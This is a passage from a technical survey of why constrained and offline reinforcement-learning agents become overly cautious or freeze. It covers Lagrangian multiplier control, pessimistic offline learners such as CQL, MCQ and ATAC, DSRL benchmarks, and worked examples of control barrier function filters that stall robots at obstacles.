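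That experiment also represents a less extreme case, in which the learner can obey a rule but takes a long time to learn how, and the multiplier grows in the meantime.

### Steadying the multiplier

Even under a constraint that the agent can meet, the multiplier may climb too high and freeze the agent until it comes down again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* computes the multiplier from three terms, whose initials (proportional, integral, derivative) give the method its name:

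$$\lambda_k = \max\big\{0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\max(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\big\}.$$

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, and I is the running sum of Δ, kept at or above zero. The three K values each set the strength of one term. The last term raises the multiplier when cost is rising, even if cost is still below the limit, but does nothing when cost is falling.

The earlier robot shows what the proportional term does. Suppose K_P is 1, K_I is 0.035 and K_D is 0. The robot's first shortcut exceeds the limit by 4, so the multiplier jumps to 4.14, instead of the 0.14 that the integral term alone would give, and the robot immediately switches to the detour. The detour exactly meets the limit, so the proportional term falls to zero, the multiplier drops to 0.14 and the robot takes the shortcut again. It alternates until its eighth shortcut brings the integral term to 1.12,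 which is enough to keep it on the detour without the proportional term.

The integral term can also keep the robot frozen. If this term has reached 20 when the robot stops, the proportional term subtracts only 1, and the freeze lasts about 370 updates instead of 400. A proportional term of this strength helps mainly by making the learner react before the integral term grows large.

Simply making the ordinary multiplier faster can lower the return. In an experiment with a four-legged robot that presses buttons, a large K_I without a proportional term removed the swings in cost, but the multiplier jumped between its extremes, which interrupted the robot's learning, and the return was lower. A K_I a hundred times smaller, combined with a proportional term, kept the multiplier fairly steady and the return high. The limit was 200 in both cases, so the lower return came from the update.

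Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, go further. Their controller estimates the combined effect of noise and policy changes on cost and corrects the multiplier for it. It also starts with a loose limit and tightens it gradually. If the initial cost is 100 and steady and the final limit is 25, the temporary limit at time t is

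$$25 + 75\,(1 + ct)\,e^{-ct}.$$

With c = 0.1, it is about 80 at time 10 and 28 at time 50. In theory, this should reduce the heavy early penalties that Mani and colleagues blame for lasting caution, although the method's stated purpose is to prevent swings and violations.

Most of the published figures measure violations. For a simulated racing car driving to goals, PPO exceeded its limit 81% of the time during training with an ordinary multiplier, 72% with the PID version and 47% with the new one. Average cost was 54, 49 and 30 respectively. These figures can't rule out over-caution, because a parked car would probably have an even lower cost.

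In the final results on a swimming robot trained with TRPO, another common learning algorithm, replacing PID control with the new controller raised average reward from 28.7 to 36.3 and lowered cost from 21.3 to 19.0. The limit therefore had not forced the lower reward under PID control. With PPO, the new controller made the agent safer but no better at the task. Cost fell from 22.4 to 16.8, and reward fell slightly, from 30.1 to 29.4.

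### A separate price for each state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, which can make an agent too cautious on open ground and too bold near hazards. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that use a neural network to set a different multiplier for each state.

Such a network can cause collapse in a new way. Because it treats similar states alike, raising the penalty at a hazard may also raise it at safe places nearby. In one test, an existing network of this kind could not clearly separate hazards from safe ground, and at high speeds it assigned a high penalty almost everywhere. The island agent's low values had much the same effect, although that error was in the expected reward, not the penalty.

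The new method trains the network towards a calculated target price instead of nudging it after each violation. It also uses an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a quadratic term to the penalty. For a single cost limit, the learner then maximises

$$J(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max\{0,\;\lambda + \rho\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\}^2 - \lambda^2\Big),$$

where ρ sets the strength of the quadratic term. With the ordinary penalty, the three-option robot abandons the detour completely as soon as the multiplier passes 6. With ρ = 5, the best response changes gradually. At a multiplier of 8.5 the robot still takes the detour in half of its episodes, and it stops going out only at 11. A moderate overshoot thus makes it less active instead of freezing it, though a multiplier of 20 would still keep it at home.

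The researchers tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. On the harder button tasks, they describe the PID multiplier and the older multiplier network as excessively conservative, while an ordinary multiplier and two other methods violated the constraint badly. The new method achieved high return and low cost. All the multiplier methods compared used SAC as the underlying learner, so differences between their multipliers probably explain most of the gap in their results.

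The original constraint requires zero expected future cost in every state, but the researchers relaxed this limit to 0.1 in these experiments to prevent overly conservative policies. Their convergence proof also leaves a gap between theory and practice, because it assumes that return and cost have a convex structure, which CMDPs generally lack when described directly in terms of policies.

### Changing what the policy can express

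A learner may also be too cautious because its policy cannot represent a better way of acting. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Many learners draw each action from a bell curve around one preferred value, and a wide curve centred between the two routes makes steering into the obstacle the most likely action. A learner can avoid this by choosing one side, but the task is easier with a policy that can represent both.

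*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. Such a policy can favour several separate actions. Guiding the refinement with the ordinary Lagrangian gave less stable results than using the augmented Lagrangian, because errors in the estimated cost and swings in the multiplier kept changing which actions looked good.

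One of the methods they compared with their own confines the agent to an estimated safe region. They report that it had low reward and low cost, and they call it overly conservative. If the estimated region is smaller than the true one, the agent has to give up safe actions. Their method met the cost limits on every task tested and earned higher average returns, so the limits did not require so much caution.

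The experiments also suggest that the quadratic term alone is not enough. Cheng and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they added an augmented Lagrangian to SAC. In the multiplier-network comparison, SAC with a single augmented multiplier had smaller swings, but often lower return. Both groups got better results when they also changed either the policy or how the multiplier varies between states.

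Two groups disagree about which learners are prone to over-caution. Cheng and colleagues classify multiplier methods in general as unstable but not conservative, whereas the other group found two multiplier methods too conservative on button tasks. The difference probably depends on how each method was tuned and when the multiplier overshot, so knowing which algorithm an agent used does not reliably explain why it collapsed.

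### What another learner's success establishes

If one learner does the task within the limit, the constraint did not make the task impossible for the others. For example, the ant failed badly with a fixed multiplier but ran well with a PID-controlled one. The inference holds only if the successful agent's final policy meets the same limit, measured with the same cost signal. One learner's success doesn't show that the constraint was harmless, because a strict limit may make a good policy much harder to find.

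Failure by several learners is weaker evidence, since they may share a weakness. For example, Roy and colleagues' 343 penalty agents all relied on weights fixed in advance, so running more agents of the same kind would not have made the case against the constraint much stronger.

An agent's success also doesn't show that the constraint expresses what its designer meant. Roy and colleagues' lava rule allows an agent to spend 1% of its steps in lava, which is five steps in a 500-step episode. This may be acceptable to a game designer, but the same rule would be badly misspecified for a real robot that lava would destroy on contact, because a successful agent might destroy the robot without breaking the rule.

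The pen task has a similar ambiguity. Mani and colleagues set its limit to 0.1 because agents with a limit of zero learned nothing. A hand that turns the pen well and drops it in 8% of episodes meets that limit, but whether it is good enough depends on the consequences of dropping the pen.

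## Pessimism in learning from fixed datasets

The agents in the experiments so far could try an action and see the result. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent trains only on stored records, such as hospital files or driving logs. This suits tasks where trial and error would be dangerous, but it adds another source of over-caution, because most offline methods discourage unfamiliar actions whether or not anyone has written a safety constraint.

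### Why untested actions look good

Offline learners usually estimate the *value* of each action in each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. For a recorded action, the learner adds the recorded reward to the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the best-looking action in the next state may be one that nobody took. Its value is then a guess, and choosing the maximum favours guesses that are too high.

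Suppose ten untested actions are all worth 0, and the learner's guesses have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten guesses will be about 1.5 on average. The learner uses that highest guess to estimate the value of the previous state, so the overestimate spreads backwards through the task. An agent that could act would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, which an offline agent cannot do.

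The effect can be severe. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compared several learners on 15 datasets of simulated running and hopping robots from D4RL, a standard collection. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. SAC, which does not correct for the problem, averaged 9.0. Behaviour cloning, which just copies the recorded actions, averaged 49.6. Most of the pessimistic methods scored between 67 and 79, so some pessimism clearly helps.

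### A penalty for rare actions

*Pessimistic value iteration*, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proposed in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each value. Agents that explore often receive a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and this penalty is the same bonus with its sign reversed. With a small number of states and actions, the penalty can depend on how often each pair appears in the data:

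$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V(s')\big] - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

Here n(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in state s, and β sets the strength of the pessimism. The hats mark estimates from the data, and V̂(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the task.

The three-option robot from earlier shows what happens when β is too large. Leave out the shortcut and the cost limit, and suppose the dataset contains 10,000 episodes of staying put, with a return of 0, and 25 episodes of the detour, with a return of 6. The penalty is β/100 for staying and β/5 for the detour:

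| β | Staying | Detour (25 records) | Detour (100 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | −0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| 40 | −0.4 | −2 | 2 |

With only 25 records of the detour, the robot stays put once β is above about 32, even though it has no cost limit and the data correctly show that the detour is better. With 75 more records, it would go out even at a β of 40.

Jin and colleagues separate two ways in which limited data can mislead a learner. A poor action may look good because a few records happen to show high rewards for it, and pessimism removes this error. The dataset may also lack the actions that the best policy takes. No algorithm can correct this, so a low return can be the best that a dataset allows. They prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, their method does nearly as well as any algorithm could with the same data.

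### Conservative Q-Learning

Counting doesn't work when states are camera images or joint angles, because the same state almost never occurs twice. Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, instead changes how the value network learns. One common version minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

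where y is the usual target, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The last term is ordinary value learning. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down whichever values are highest, while the term after it pushes up the values of recorded actions. The weight α sets the strength of both.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, when α is large enough, the estimated value of the agent's policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. Their agents often reached two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. But guarding against overestimates doesn't ensure that the estimates rank actions correctly.

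Suppose the robot stayed put in 90% of the recorded episodes, again with a return of 0, and took the detour in the other 10%, with a return of 6. For a single decision like this, minimising the loss gives each action a learned value equal to its average return minus α(p/q − 1), where q is the action's share of the data and p is its softmax probability under the learned values.

| α | Staying | Detour |
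|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.72 | −0.49 |

The order reverses when α is about 1.35. Above that, a robot that always takes the highest-valued action never goes out. If it instead picks each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to that action's value, a very large α makes it copy the data and take the detour in about 10% of episodes.

Adding a million records in the same proportions would not change the 1.35, because this penalty depends on an action's share of the data, not its count. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as the dataset grows. An engineer who collects more data but keeps the old α may therefore have an agent that is more cautious than necessary.

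### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimism can determine an agent's behaviour almost regardless of its reward. They took existing datasets and replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They then trained about 16,000 agents on the altered datasets, using five kinds of offline learner.

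One of the learners, ATAC, trains a policy against a deliberately pessimistic critic. The table gives its scores on six D4RL datasets. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, and "replay" data come from many policies of varying skill.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random actions | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
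| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The hopper's true reward is for staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward penalises both. Yet on the medium dataset, the agent trained with the negated reward outperformed the one trained with the true reward. It stayed upright for an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for the true-reward agent and 457 in the recorded runs. An engineer who had accidentally reversed the sign of the reward would have seen excellent performance and had no reason to look for a mistake.

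Two details of the method weaken the result a little. When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they removed the records of the falls themselves from the hopper and walker datasets. As a check, they also trained on the true reward without those records. The hopper's score on medium data barely changed (88.1), but on random-action data it rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards there came from the missing falls. They also chose how strong the pessimism was for each dataset and type of reward by comparing true scores, so even the zero-reward agents benefited slightly from the true reward.

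The effect also depends on the learner. CQL scored 81.4 on the walker's medium data with the true reward, but only 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the three wrong rewards.

### The constraint nobody wrote

Li and colleagues explain these results by proving that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a CMDP, even though nobody gave it a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0.$$

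The reward r̃ is whatever the dataset contains, even if it is wrong. The cost c_μ is 1 for any state and action outside the range of the data and 0 otherwise, so the constraint forbids leaving that range.

The proof starts from the fact that many reward functions agree with the records and differ only outside the data. A pessimistic learner optimises for the worst of these, so under each of them its policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays within the data. One such reward function is r̃ − λc_μ, which matches the records exactly because c_μ is zero throughout the data. It is also the penalised reward in the Lagrangian of the CMDP above. When λ is large, a policy that scores well under this reward must rarely leave the data, so it nearly solves the CMDP. Stronger pessimism allows a larger λ. The proof assumes that the data cover everything the truly best policy does, which ensures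 that some policy satisfies the constraint. It applies to ATAC and several other algorithms, but not to CQL.

This hidden constraint complicates the earlier test for an unused cost limit, which assumed the agent had no other constraint. An offline agent may leave its whole written limit unused because the unwritten limit of zero binds instead, in which case raising the written limit would have no effect.

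The hidden constraint also covers the agent's whole future, which distinguishes it from copying. Li and colleagues built a grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. The recording stopped whenever a run touched the lava. An agent that copied the recorded actions failed, but an agent trained with pessimistic value iteration reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards. The algorithm gave the lowest value to runs that ended early, and a run that reached the key could stay there indefinitely.

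### When the data help and when they harm

Under a reward of zero, every policy that stays within the data is equally good, so the result depends on how well those policies do the real task. Li and colleagues call a dataset *positively biased* if even the worst policy that approximately solves the hidden CMDP has a true return close to the best possible. Expert data have this property because a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Data can also have it when bad runs end early. A hopper's run stops when it falls, so longer runs usually have higher scores. Half-cheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones, and in most cases wrong rewards there gave at best about the same score as copying.

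They suggest measuring the bias by training on the wrong rewards and comparing the worst result with the best achievable return:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\; 0\}}.$$

With scores in place of returns and 100 as the best score, the estimate for ATAC is about 12 on the hopper's medium data and 1.7 on the half-cheetah's mixture of medium and expert data. When the estimate is high, a good score is poor evidence that the agent has learned anything from its reward.

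The same test helps diagnose a collapsed agent. If the agent stands still under the true reward and all three wrong ones, the data and the pessimism are probably the cause, and adjusting the reward is unlikely to help. If it moves under a zero reward but stands still under the true one, the recorded reward is a more likely cause.

More varied data can make a wrong reward more harmful, because the agent has more ways to do the task badly while staying within the data. The hopper's replay dataset produced the highest score with the true reward, but negating the reward cut that score by more than half.

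The bias can also work against the designer, and Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward will then not produce the right behaviour. Their example is racial or gender bias in historical records, which new reward labels may not correct. Inaction could arise in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot's log stops when it hands over a parcel, without marking the task as finished, while logs of idle runs continue for the full hour. Delivering a parcel then takes the robot into situations the data doesn't cover, while idling keeps it within the data, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner will idle.

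Li and colleagues prevented this problem in their tests on 15 robot-arm tasks by ending each run at success and marking the last state as final. With that change, ATAC and a similar algorithm usually did about as well as copying or better, even with wrong rewards. In the original tasks, every run lasts 500 steps whether or not it succeeds, and the data generally have no helpful bias.

### Evidence that pessimism goes too far

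Lyu and colleagues argue that methods like CQL are more pessimistic than necessary. Their method, MCQ, gives an unfamiliar action a value just below that of the best familiar action in the same state. This value is low enough to keep the agent from choosing the unfamiliar action, but it avoids the sharp drop in value that CQL can create at the edge of the data. They prove that, in the idealised version of MCQ, the resulting policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the data.

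MCQ averaged 79.2 on the 15 datasets, compared with 67.3 for CQL. On the three datasets of random actions, MCQ averaged 25.8 and CQL 10.2, and on the three medium datasets they averaged 77.9 and 57.8. The gain was smallest on the three expert datasets, where MCQ averaged 104.9 and CQL 100.4, because a policy loses little performance by staying close to recorded behaviour that is already good.

On the half-cheetah's random data, SAC scored 29.7 with no pessimism, ahead of CQL at 17.5 and every other method. CQL's low score may only reflect its pessimism setting, α. Li and colleagues tried four values of α on the same dataset, and CQL scored 30.7 with the smallest, 0.1. On the half-cheetah's expert data, the best of the four was 100. An α that suits one dataset can therefore be a thousand times too strong for another, even when the robot and task are the same.

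Lyu and colleagues give more direct evidence by varying the weight that MCQ puts on recorded actions relative to unfamiliar ones, while keeping the robot, data and reward the same. Weights of 0.7 or more generally worked well. Performance dropped significantly at low weights, and the value estimates collapsed at 0.5 and 0.3. There was no constraint, so the pessimism must have caused the failure.

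A score of about 30 on the hopper's random data doesn't prove that a learner has used its reward well. MCQ scored 31.8 there and CQL scored 7.9, which makes MCQ appear much better at finding reward in poor data, but ATAC scored 30.5 on the same dataset with the reward negated. The MCQ and ATAC experiments treated the records of falls differently, so the comparison is not exact.

Researchers are still trying to reduce this over-caution. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) estimate values from several steps of each recorded run instead of one, which moves the estimates closer to the true value of the recorded behaviour. They report that this reduces excessive pessimism and clearly outperforms one-step methods on the D4RL benchmark.

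### Adding a written cost limit

In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) released DSRL, a collection of datasets for studying offline learning with explicit safety constraints. DSRL contains more than 75,000 recorded runs of 38 simulated tasks, including the goal, button, push and circle tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The researchers collected the runs by training agents under many different cost limits, then removed some of the runs that were too similar.

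DSRL divides an agent's cost by the cost limit and counts any result up to 1 as safe. It scales return so that the lowest recorded for the task is 0 and the highest is 1 (100 in the original version). Liu and colleagues rank safety first and reward second, and say they want to avoid overly conservative agents, but a robot that never moved would pass the safety test on many of these tasks.

The usual scoring can also hide failures. As *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, researchers test each method at three cost limits (20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks), and published tables often average the results. An agent with a cost of 30 at every limit would have scaled costs, meaning cost divided by the limit, of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their average is 0.875, which looks safe because it is below 1, even though the agent broke the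 strictest limit. An average would also make it hard to spot an agent that froze only at the strictest limit.

Li and colleagues tested whether pessimism alone could keep agents safe on 16 of these datasets. They deleted every step with a nonzero cost and trained ATAC on the rest, with no cost signal and no limit. They then compared it with the best specialised safe-learning method for each task, which had the full data and knew the limit. The table gives scaled reward, with scaled cost in parentheses:

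| Task | ATAC, unsafe steps deleted | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, simple robot | 0.58 (0.94) | 0.71 (0.98) |
| Push 1, simple robot | 0.18 (0.51) | 0.33 (0.86) |
| Push 2, simple robot | 0.10 (0.68) | 0.23 (0.99) |
| Button 1, simple robot | 0.08 (0.82) | 0.13 (1.35) |
| Button 1, car | −0.06 (1.25) | 0.21 (1.60) |
| Circle 1, simple robot | 0.40 (2.79) | 0.59 (0.69) |

ATAC was safe on nine of the 16 tasks and the specialised methods on seven, which supports the claim that pessimism can act as a safety constraint when the data are safe. On all four circle tasks, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, since the other methods struggled too.

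Some of the safe agents did very little. On the second push task, ATAC earned a tenth of the recorded range of returns and left about a third of the allowed cost unused. A specialised method earned more than twice as much while staying just within its limits on average, so the cost limit probably did not cause ATAC's low return. The deleted data or the pessimism is a more likely cause.

The result on the first button task is less clear. ATAC's reward of 0.08 was the highest of any safe agent in the comparison, so a benchmark that ranks safe agents by reward would put it first. The car did even worse on its version of the task, with less reward than the worst recorded run and too much cost.

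### Separating the limit, the pessimism and the data

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common form of the offline problem in which the agent maximises return subject to a cost limit and a separate limit ε on how far its policy may differ from the one that collected the data. An engineer can loosen either limit without changing the other.

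Suppose the robot again has all three options and a cost limit of 1, but its dataset contains only staying put (90% of episodes) and the shortcut (10%), not the detour. The shortcut has a return of 10 and a cost of 5.

| What the agent may do | Cost limit | Best policy | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the data exactly (ε = 0) | 1 | Shortcut in 10% of episodes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copy the data exactly (ε = 0) | 5 | Shortcut in 10% of episodes | 1 | 0.5 |
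| Mix recorded actions freely | 1 | Shortcut in 20% of episodes | 2 | 1 |
| Mix recorded actions freely | 5 | Shortcut in every episode | 10 | 5 |
| Mix freely, with detours added to the data | 1 | Detour in every episode | 6 | 1 |

In the first row, pessimism keeps the return low, so raising the cost limit has no effect. In the third row, the cost limit binds, and raising it would increase the return only by making the robot more dangerous. The underlying problem is that the dataset lacks the one option that is both safe and useful. Adding some recorded detours triples the return at the same cost.

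*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that a smaller cost budget implies a more conservative policy. A smaller budget need not cause collapse, however. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports high rewards on DSRL under strict cost budgets. Its method repeatedly adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost and passes the result to an ordinary offline learner. If such an agent does its task under the same limit and with the same data as an agent that collapsed, its witness policy rules out both the limit and the data as the cause of the collapse.

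When no learner does well, the data may be at fault. One of DSRL's filters can test this by deleting runs within a chosen range of cost and return. Liu and colleagues use it to remove low-cost, high-return runs, so that the remaining data resembles data from operators who were too timid or too reckless. If an agent does its task when trained on the full dataset but collapses when trained without those runs, with the same limit and the same pessimism, the missing runs caused the collapse.

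Theorists measure such gaps with a *concentrability coefficient*. For each action in each state, they divide how often a good policy would take it by how often that combination appears in the data, and the coefficient is the largest ratio. If the best policy always takes the detour and the detour makes up one record in 400, the coefficient is 400. If the detour never appears, the coefficient is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, and advises engineers not to deploy an offline policy until they have collected better data. Even a finite coefficient isn't always enough. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) lists cases in which the data cover a good policy but no algorithm can learn it from a reasonable number of samples, because the learner's value estimates cannot generalise well enough.

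Datasets may also contain no unsafe runs. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies this case and gives the learner a description of the constraint to make up for the missing examples. Without something like that description, the cost signal is zero throughout the data and a cost limit has no effect. Pessimism would then be the agent's only protection, and it would discourage harmless unfamiliar actions as strongly as dangerous ones.

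Practice can give the agent the missing experience if it is safe enough, but an agent that starts out too pessimistic may take a while to benefit. Lyu and colleagues gave agents trained offline 100,000 further steps of trial and error, and MCQ outperformed the more pessimistic methods on all six datasets. They attribute the other methods' poor results to excessive caution carried over from offline training.

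## Proofs and trials of robots that freeze

The collapsed agents in the previous sections had learned to be idle. A robot can also freeze while its controller is still commanding motion, because a safety filter cancels the commands before they reach the wheels. Many filters follow an explicit formula, so we can calculate where the robot will stop and whether it will move again.

### A stop worked out by hand

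A *control barrier function* is a number h, computed from the robot's state, that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. A filter built on one allows h to fall, but only at a limited rate, and the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge. For a robot that moves at exactly the velocity u it receives, the rule is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot u \;\ge\; -a\,h(x).$$

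The left side is the rate at which h changes, and the positive number a sets how quickly the robot may approach danger. If the desired velocity breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted velocity.

Suppose a round obstacle of radius 1 metre is centred at (0, 0) and the goal is at (3, 0). The desired velocity, in metres per second, is the goal minus the robot's position (x, y). A suitable barrier function is h = x² + y² − 1, which is zero on the obstacle's edge.

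A robot at (−1, 0) is touching the obstacle on the side away from the goal, and its desired velocity is (4, 0). At that point h is 0 and ∇h is (−2, 0), so the rule becomes −2uₓ ≥ 0, meaning the robot may move sideways or backwards but not forwards. The permitted velocity closest to (4, 0) is (0, 0), so the robot stops. A sideways velocity of (0, 1) would start moving it around the obstacle, but the squared distance from (0, 1) to (4, 0) is 17, compared with 16 from (0, 0).

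A robot that starts further back on the same line creeps towards the same point, (−1, 0), and never gets past it. With a = 1, the filter cuts its speed from 5 to 0.75 at (−2, 0), and from 4.5 to about 0.42 at (−1.5, 0).

The robot fails to reach its goal because the filter compares velocities only at the present moment and cannot account for progress that a sideways step now would allow later. The constraint is not the cause, since it only forbids entering the obstacle, and a path around the obstacle obeys it.

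### When the stopping point attracts

If the robot is slightly off the line, it slides past. Let φ be the angle around the obstacle's edge between the robot and the stopping point. The filter removes the part of the desired velocity that points into the obstacle and leaves the part along the edge, which is 3 sin φ and points away from the stopping point. Starting from an angle of 1 degree, the robot moves at 0.05 metres per second at first but speeds up as the angle grows. After about 1.7 seconds it has gone far enough around that the filter no longer changes its velocity. An initial angle a thousand times smaller would delay this only to about 4 seconds, so ordinary sensor noise would probably free a real robot.

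A stopping point of this kind is a *saddle point*: it attracts the robot along one line and repels it in other directions.

A flat obstacle is worse. Suppose the obstacle is a block whose near face runs from (−1, −2) to (−1, 2). At (−1, 1) the desired velocity is (4, −1), and the filter reduces it to (0, −1). The robot slides back to the middle of the face and stops there, and it returns if something pushes it sideways.

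The difference is whether moving along the edge brings the robot closer to its goal. On the round obstacle, a step to either side of (−1, 0) shortens the straight-line distance to the goal, but on the flat face a step to either side lengthens it, so the robot would have to move away from the goal before it could get closer.

The desired motion can also create a trap. *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability from the Choice of Control Barrier* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) simulates a robot with its goal at (0, 0) and a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0). The controller corrected errors in the y direction five times as strongly as errors in the x direction. As a result, the stopping point at (3, 0) attracted the robot, and a saddle point lay on each side of it, at about (2.5, 0.87) and (2.5, −0.87). A robot touching the obstacle anywhere between the saddle points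 slides back to (3, 0).

The same calculation shows that (3, 0) attracts only if the y correction is more than three times as strong as the x correction. With equal corrections, it would be a harmless saddle point. An engineer could therefore free this robot by changing its controller, without changing the constraint or the filter.

### Proofs about unwanted stops

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that attracting stops can occur with a single round obstacle and a robot that moves exactly as commanded. They studied a widely used controller that handles the goal and the obstacle in one calculation. The controller tries to reduce a goal function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, at a set rate. It must obey the barrier rule but may miss the target rate for V,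 with a penalty set by p.

Such a robot can stop on the obstacle's edge where the gradients of V and h line up, so that ∇V = k∇h for some k ≥ 0. Reis and colleagues proved that the stop attracts if

$$H_V - k\,H_h \succ 0,$$

where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how V and h curve. The symbol ≻ 0 means that the matrix is positive in every direction. Roughly, the stop attracts if V curves more sharply than the obstacle does.

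In their simulations, V was 3x² + ½y², and the obstacle had radius 1.5 and was centred at (0, 3). The unwanted stop was at its top, (0, 4.5). If h is half the difference between the squared distance from the centre and the squared radius, k is 3 and the matrix has diagonal entries 3 and −2. Read literally, the condition fails because of the −2, but that entry applies to the direction into the obstacle, where the barrier rule controls the motion anyway. The entry along the edge is 3, and the point does attract. For the hand-worked obstacle of radius 1, the corresponding entry is −3, which agrees with the sideways velocity of 3 sin φ away from the stop.

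Even a robot that started well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4), got trapped and failed to reach its goal. To prevent this, Reis and colleagues rotate the goal function as the robot approaches the obstacle, so that the two gradients never line up. With this change, every simulated run from the same starting points reached the goal.

Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, point out that this remedy merely assumes that its set of rules always has a solution. They also analyse stops in open space, which can occur because the combined controller is allowed to reduce V more slowly than intended. Suppose a machine drifts away from its target position at a speed equal to its distance x from that position. Let V be x²/2, and let the controller try to reduce V at a rate of V while minimising the squared control effort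 plus p times the squared shortfall in that rate. The machine then settles √(2/p) from its target, which is 1 metre when p is 2 and 0.1 metres when p is 200.

Their modified controller removes every unwanted stop in the interior of the safe region and one type of stop on its boundary. It also ensures that a robot that starts near the goal converges to it. The method requires no assumptions beyond those of the original controller, but it can leave other boundary stops.

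A filter that adjusts a separate controller, as in the hand-worked example, cannot create stops in open space. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* and gave an exact test for the stops that remain. For a robot that moves as commanded, a point is an unwanted stop if it lies on the edge of the safe region and the desired velocity there equals δ∇h for some negative δ, which means the velocity points straight into the obstacle. At (−1, 0), the desired velocity (4, 0) is −2 times ∇h = (−2, 0), so the robot stops. At (1, 0), on the far side, the desired velocity (2, 0) is +1 times ∇h = (2, 0), so the robot drives away.

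They also found that for a robot in a plane with one bounded obstacle, the number of unwanted stops is odd and there is one more saddle point than there are attracting points, as long as every stop is one or the other. The hand-worked obstacle has one saddle point, and Chen and colleagues' obstacle has two saddle points and one attracting point.

There is always at least one point where the robot stops, unless it can circle forever instead. Some starting points lead left around the obstacle and others lead right, and a controller that changes smoothly with position can't send the robot either way from the line dividing them. If the safe region is a closed room instead, the number of stopping points is even and may be zero, and half of them attract the robot from nearby.

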